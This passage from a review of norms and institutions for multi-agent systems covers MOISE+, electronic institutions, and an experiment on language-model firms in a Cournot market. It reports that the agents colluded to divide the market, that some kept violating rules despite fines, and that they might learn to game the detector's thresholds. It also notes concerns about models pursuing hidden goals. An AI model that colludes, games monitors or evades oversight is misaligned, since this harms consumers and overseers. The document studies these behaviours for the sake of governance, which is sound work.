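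| What the designer fixes | Roles, scenes and permitted messages | Roles, group sizes, goal trees, missions and norms | Roles, objectives, norms and landmarks |
| Shared goals | Not represented | A tree of goals for each scheme | Objectives of roles and results of scenes |
| Who carries messages | Governors | Agents communicate directly | Left to the implementation |
| What an agent may refuse | To speak, or to join a scene | A permitted mission freely; an obligatory one in breach of a norm | A contract, or a particular way of reaching a landmark |

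In the paper example, Jomi sends a reference straight to Olivier without involving the organization. MOISE+ therefore avoids passing every message through central software, but it also can't stop an agent from sending a false or abusive one. A governor can at least block any message that the scene doesn't allow.

D'Inverno and colleagues argue that MOISE's infrastructure covers only the equivalent of a single scene. That is too strong if they mean that only one activity can happen at a time. Hübner defines an organization as containing sets of groups and schemes, and one group can be responsible for several schemes. The paper-writing example has two schemes, and a missed deadline in the writing scheme creates a duty in the monitoring scheme.

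The criticism is fairer if it concerns movement between activities, because MOISE+ has no counterpart to the scene network of an electronic institution. In the tutorial, the agent Jaime, rather than the organization, starts the next paper when one is finished, because its programmer wrote a rule for that. OperA does have a scene network. The one for the Knowledge Market contains 13 scenes, including the start and the end.

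### Tests with learning agents

The examples so far show only that the specifications can run. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they improve results, using agents that learn by trial and error. It translates MOISE+ roles into limits on the actions an agent can choose, and goals into bonuses for reaching useful intermediate states. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how strictly a role binds the agent, and at 1 the agent can choose only actions that the role allows.

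The researchers compared agents trained with and without an organization in four simulations. In three of them, they also tried a version with roles but no goals:

| Simulation | Reward with no organization | Reward with roles only | Reward with MOISE+ | Violations with no organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators chasing prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 12.3% |
| Team cooking | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 7.1% |
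| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 7.8% |
| Network defense | 162.4 | Not tested | 188.9 | 12.2% |

With MOISE+ at its strictest setting, violations necessarily fell to zero in all four simulations, because the software removed the forbidden actions from the agents' options. The rise in rewards, between 12% and 23%, is more informative because it suggests that the rules helped the agents find good strategies by giving them fewer bad ones to try.

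Roles alone accounted for less than half of the gain in each simulation where the researchers tested them, and for almost none of it in the cooking game. This supports the original argument for adding shared plans to MOISE. But training with goals also adds bonuses to the reward, so the comparison is fair only if the reported totals exclude those bonuses.

The organization also had to suit the task. Soulé and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand and made sure they covered every situation the agents could observe. They expect the method to struggle where roles are unclear or change over time. In preliminary results, training time grew almost in proportion to the number of constraints.

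### Language-model agents

Agents based on language models have renewed interest in this work. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 governance proposal, names both MOISE+ and electronic institutions among its foundations. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that current systems of these agents generally don't model norms, institutions or roles, and that developers risk reinventing existing ideas from multi-agent research.

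They suggest starting with a conventional agent and using a language model for particular parts of its work. The model would handle the practical details of a complex action, such as booking a trip, and the agent would check that the result was as expected. This could reduce MOISE's reliance on self-reported progress, if the agent can check the result. A flight's date is much easier to check than the quality of a section of a paper.

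Dignum and Dignum also warn against reducing norms to a set of constraints. People normally obey speed limits, but they accept that a driver may break one to get a woman in labor to the hospital. An agent that treats norms as constraints can't make such exceptions. Their paper argues the point without testing it, so it doesn't establish that language-model agents would judge exceptions well.

### What the approach costs

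The paper-writing example involves three agents, yet its specification has 3 roles, 13 goals, 5 missions and 8 norms. The program generated from it is about five pages long. Somebody has to write the specification, check that the norms have the intended effect and revise it when the work changes. For three cooperative agents with a common programmer, putting the plan in their code would probably be easier. The effort makes more sense when the same organization will serve many groups or admit agents from outside.

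Those agents also need to understand the organization. An agent in MOISE+ has to recognize an obligation, find out which goals it involves and report when it has achieved them. OperA agents that negotiate their own contracts must also weigh the role's duties against their owners' interests. A language model may be able to read a role description or contract without special programming. But an agent that understands a duty may still not carry it out, and the founding paper on MOISE+ explicitly leaves open whether and how agents will follow the organization's norms.

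## Can institutions restrain agents that are able to break the rules?

An institution can restrain agents that are able to break its rules if it detects enough violations and its penalties outweigh what the agents gain. The most direct evidence with language-model agents comes from a simulated market, where a system of warnings and fines reduced severe collusion from half of the runs to one run in eighteen. A written ban had little effect. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the fines.

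### Should agents be able to break norms?

D'Inverno and colleagues report three arguments for norms that agents can break. One is that people can break laws, and software that regulates agents may have to function like a complex legal system. But the law often punishes violations because it can't prevent them. Police can't stop every driver from speeding, whereas a market's software can reject every bid that exceeds the bidder's credit. The argument is stronger for rules like "negotiate in good faith", which someone has to interpret after the agent has acted.

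Another argument for letting agents break norms is that a violation can serve the common goal. A warehouse robot might need to enter a closed aisle to stop a leak. However, the agent that decides on the exception may have interests of its own, so violable norms are more attractive for a team than for competing traders. D'Inverno and colleagues consider strong enforcement paramount in systems such as auctions and polls, where wrongdoing can do serious harm.

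Autonomy still seems useful when an agent can't choose to disobey, contrary to the remaining argument for allowing violations. A buyer who can't overbid still decides what to buy and how much to offer. A more practical reason for letting agents disobey is that rules contain mistakes, like the one in the published fish auction that would have prevented every sale.

Designers often can't make it impossible for agents to break the rules. Software can't force an agent to pay, and it can't easily block collusion, because each step may be harmless on its own. For example, two firms can collude by each dropping the product that the other makes more cheaply, without either taking a forbidden action.

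### What enforcement requires

Enforcement is simple if a central authority can observe every violation, because each one then triggers a set consequence. d'Inverno and colleagues note that when the authority can observe only some violations, the system needs explicit enforcement mechanisms, such as agents with policing roles, and perhaps procedures for assigning blame and repairing harm.

Assigning blame depends heavily on good records. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) simulated a mining settlement where saboteurs cut supports at night and the mine faces collapsed days later. A tribunal with fixed rules then judged the cause. In one version, the records also kept the last reading before each warning sign, so the tribunal could tell a sudden change from a long-standing problem. Across 107 sabotage cases, this reduced false accusations from 44 to 4 and raised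 correct verdicts from 35 to 75. The other 28 stayed unexplained in both versions. No language models took part, so the improvement came entirely from the records and how the tribunal used them.

Choosing the size of a sanction is also difficult. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, point out that a fixed penalty may be too weak to deter violations or so strong that it harms the whole system, for instance by driving out a useful member. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) proposes scaling the penalty to the seriousness of the offense and punishing less often when punishment hasn't worked. Punishing less often saves effort, but an agent that ignores its penalties for long enough could escape them.

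Norms may also change while agents are still learning to follow them. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (COINE 2025), Cheang, José and Sichman studied both factors in games where the players' interests partly conflict.

Finally, offenders need a way to regain good standing, because an agent that remains penalized whatever it does has no reason to start complying.

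### The Cournot experiment

A second paper titled *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, tested monitoring, escalating sanctions and a way back to good standing together in January 2026. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms could each make two products. One firm had a cost of $40 per unit for the first product and $50 for the second, and the other firm had the reverse. In the earlier study that the experiment replicates, the price of each product was:

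P = 100 − Q/2

Here Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn $1,444 a round. If each firm instead made only its cheaper product, it could sell 60 units and earn $1,800. The price would rise from about $63 to $70.

A language-model agent ran each firm, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. It could see up to 30 rounds of market history and keep notes, but it couldn't communicate directly with its competitor. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

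One condition had no rules. In another, the agents' prompts contained a ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. The ban mentioned possible monitoring but set no penalty. The last condition used a governance graph, a published map of each firm's possible standings and the permitted moves between them.

Under the graph, a detector with fixed thresholds checked for synchronized changes in output, unusually similar output, concentrated markets and specialized firms. Evidence of any of these could move a firm from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit that reduced the fine by one level, and a firm could eventually return to active standing.

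The design draws on electronic institutions. In effect, it regiments the enforcement software, which can make only the moves listed in the graph and records each one in a permanent log. Firms are instead subject to enforcement. They choose their own output, but a suspended firm can produce nothing for a fixed period.

The researchers graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion) by comparing specialization and concentration with their levels under competition. A firm with 85% of its output in one product, compared with 64% under competition, would put a run in tier 4.

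| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Specialization above competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, but the ban's effect was inconsistent. Under the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

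The graph did not work mainly by deterring violations. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action. Some firms kept breaking the rules despite the penalties. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid over $3,000 in penalties by round 25 and still had no clean rounds.

### What explains the improvement?

The detector and the collusion tiers both use concentration and specialization. The results therefore show that firms changed the behavior that the system penalized, but not necessarily that they stopped colluding. Suppose each firm made 30 units of each product. Total output and prices would be the same as if the firms had divided the market completely, and each would still earn $1,500, more than under competition. The detector might flag the similarity of the firms' outputs, but the outcome measure would put the run in tier 0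 and not count it as collusion.

Profits don't settle the question either. Total profit per run fell from $79,829 without rules to $66,815 under the graph, but fines, stronger competition or both could have caused the drop. The paper also reports a "profit excess" of 26.63 for firms without rules. That figure matches the result of comparing a whole run's profit with one round's competitive profit, so it mostly reflects the number of rounds.

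Agents under the graph also received more information than agents under the ban, whose text never changed. Every round, each firm was told its standing, its penalties and the other firm's standing, and was advised to diversify its production. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback, since no group in the experiment received the notices without the fines. The researchers also chose the fines and credits by screening several versions for their effect on severe collusion, but they tested only one version of the ban. They used fresh runs for the final comparison, which guards against a lucky choice.

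With only two firms, it is relatively easy to work out who is dividing the market with whom. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game the thresholds, and they suggest tests with three or more firms and direct communication. Stronger models may also be better at finding gaps in the rules than the small, fast ones in this experiment. Still, the improvement was large and appeared in every configuration, which is good evidence that a responsive system of rules can change behavior more than a static ban. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fines alone.

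### When does a fine deter?

The paper gives a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the system detects collusion and responds, S is the expected loss from the sanctions that follow, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. In this market, Δπ = $1,800 − $1,444 = $356. A first-level fine of 35% would take $630. If the chance of that fine is 60%, a firm expects to lose $378, which is more than it gains by colluding. At 50%, the expected loss falls to $315, and collusion becomes profitable.

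The condition is less reliable when detection takes time. The paper measures p over a monitoring window but Δπ over a single round. Suppose a firm colludes for five rounds and then faces a 60% chance of one $630 fine. Its expected fine is $378, but it has gained $1,778. The condition should then be pS ≥ nΔπ, where n is the number of rounds in which the firm collects the extra profit.

This matters because, in runs with enforcement, the first sanction took effect at about round 5 on average, and a warning costs a firm nothing. Later penalties could make up for the delay. A 100% fine would cost a colluding firm $1,800, slightly more than five rounds of extra profit, and further fines or a suspension would add to the loss. Deterrence therefore depends on how quickly and reliably the penalties increase.

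False accusations also weaken deterrence. If a colluding firm is fined S with probability p and a competing firm is fined the same amount with probability q, colluding adds only (p − q)S to a firm's expected loss. This difference is zero if the detector fines every firm, so the fines would not deter collusion.

### Punishment by other agents

Agents can also punish each other without a central enforcer. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) studied this with eight agents based on Llama 3 70B. The agents shared a restaurant bill in groups of four, and each chose a budget or premium meal. Ordering the premium meal counted as defection because the others helped pay for it.

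Each agent began with one of four strategies written into its prompt. Reluctant cooperators defected until someone punished them. Easygoing cooperators never defected or punished anyone. Cooperator-punishers punished defectors, and moralists also punished agents that failed to punish. After each meal, an agent could copy the strategy of a randomly chosen agent with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(π_B − π_A))

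Here π_A is the agent's own payoff and π_B is the other agent's. If π_B is 2 points higher than π_A, the agent has an 88% chance of copying the other agent.

The researchers ran six ten-round simulations, with two starting mixes of strategies and three settings for the cost of punishment. When the language model chose the costs itself, reluctant cooperators took over from both starting mixes. When punishment cost the offender three or six times as much as the punisher, reluctant cooperators disappeared and only moralists or cooperator-punishers remained.

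Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the results don't show that language-model agents will choose to uphold norms. The agents followed prompts that told them how to behave, and a formula determined which strategies spread. The study also ran each combination only once and included no strategy in which an agent keeps defecting after punishment.

Models may also respond differently to the same rules. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) let new agents learn from the strategies of the most successful half of the previous generation. Cooperation grew reliably with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. The option of costly punishment also affected the three models differently.

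### Getting an institution started

Punishment by other agents works only if enough of them are willing to monitor. Anagnou, Salge and Lewis modeled this mathematically, without language models, in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025). Their 20 agents can defect, contribute to a shared resource, or contribute and monitor others. In the version that favors an institution, an agent gives up 1 unit of payoff to contribute, and a defector's expected penalty is 5 units times the proportion of monitors.

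With one monitor, the expected penalty for defecting is only 0.25, which is less than the loss from cooperating. With four monitors the penalty equals that loss, and with five it is larger. An institution that would benefit everyone may therefore never start, because the first monitors take on the burden of monitoring before there are enough of them to deter anyone.

Misjudging the risk can help. Three monitors are enough if agents overestimate the expected penalty by half, but it takes six if they underestimate it by a quarter. Anagnou and colleagues also found that varied estimates made cooperation easier to start, even when agents were equally likely to guess too high or too low. But in one test, the estimates ranged from a quarter of the true penalty to four times it. If they were spread evenly on each side, the average would be more than 50% too high, so the benefit of varied estimates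 may be another effect of overestimation.

An electronic institution avoids much of the problem because its operator supplies the monitoring from the start. Someone still has to pay for it.

### Pressure from the group

Agents may also break a norm because others do. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, presented at COINE 2026, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues distinguish following a group to be accurate from following it to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. They designed separate discussion tasks for the two motives and tested six models, up to five of which showed both kinds of conformity.

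*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed readily when the group's answer was close to their own, but very little when it was far away. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. The study concludes that a few agents could lead a model astray through a series of small, plausible steps.

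These experiments tested answers, not obedience to norms. If the same tendency applies to norms, a few rule-breakers could gradually change how the others behave, even when violations bring no profit. The deterrence condition does not account for this influence.

### Checks that don't depend on the agent

Some rules can hold no matter how the agents reason. In a second set of experiments, Marsden and colleagues gave five agents duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. The software checked each action against its own record of the world. The researchers then disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, reset agents in the middle of tasks, replaced them all with language-model agents, and gave them false information.

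Performance changed greatly, but five properties held throughout. The system kept one accepted history, gave a reason for every refusal, preserved duties when the responsible agent was lost, and never accepted the same work twice or a false claim of completion. False information from a trusted source caused about 900 useless actions per run, but the system refused all 5,455 resulting attempts.

Unlike MOISE, this system didn't have to trust agents' reports of their own progress, but only because the simulation had a complete record of its world. The language-model agents made 2,581 claims of completion, all true, so they never tested the check on false claims. The experiments also didn't include a capable agent looking for a way around the system.

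### Formal norms and norms in natural language

The written ban in the Cournot experiment prohibited agents from limiting production "artificially", so they had to work out the competitive level themselves. It also required them to maximize their own firm's profit. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that natural language makes communication between agents more flexible but introduces ambiguity that formal languages were meant to avoid. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues found that long, complex prompts led to inconsistent responses.

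A formal norm states exactly what triggers a consequence. The governance graph's norms specify who must do what, under which condition, and what happens otherwise (the "or else"). For example, a firm must choose its quantities independently, and if the detector finds evidence of collusion, the firm's status changes from "active" to "warned".

Precise rules have a different weakness, because the system can only apply the measurable condition. One requirement for relief from penalties was a concentration score of 0.65 or less, which a firm could meet while holding 77% of the market for a product, compared with 64% under competition. An agent that understood the purpose of the norm could recognize that 77% was still too much. The Cournot system combined the two forms by applying formal rules and explaining their results in plain English.

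### Proposals from 2026

The companion proposal, *Institutional AI*, would extend governance graphs to AI agents generally. It argues that training alone cannot guarantee good behavior, since models may pursue hidden goals and well-behaved agents may still collude. It borrows from electronic institutions the use of explicit norms, enforcement roles and rules outside the agents. The proposal covers much more than the Cournot experiment, which tested openly profit-seeking firms, not agents trying to deceive their overseers.

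Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, proposes sixteen kinds of institution for agents that meet across the internet. The scheme shares this tradition's aim of designing the society around the agents, but its structure comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Ruan uses the scheme to assess OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, and finds at most 19% of the required functions in place. That figure measures how well the network fits Parsons's theory and doesn't show that adding the missing functions would make the network safer. Ruan acknowledges that some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around.

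Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, draws directly on electronic institutions and the distinction between regimentation and enforcement to propose how to govern agents that control heating, energy and transport. Ghoroghi argues that sanctions work only if agents value what the institution can take away, so a simulation of the building would check each command and block forbidden ones before they reached the equipment. Because the simulation could be wrong, Ghoroghi also proposes audits and a way to appeal. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the full design.
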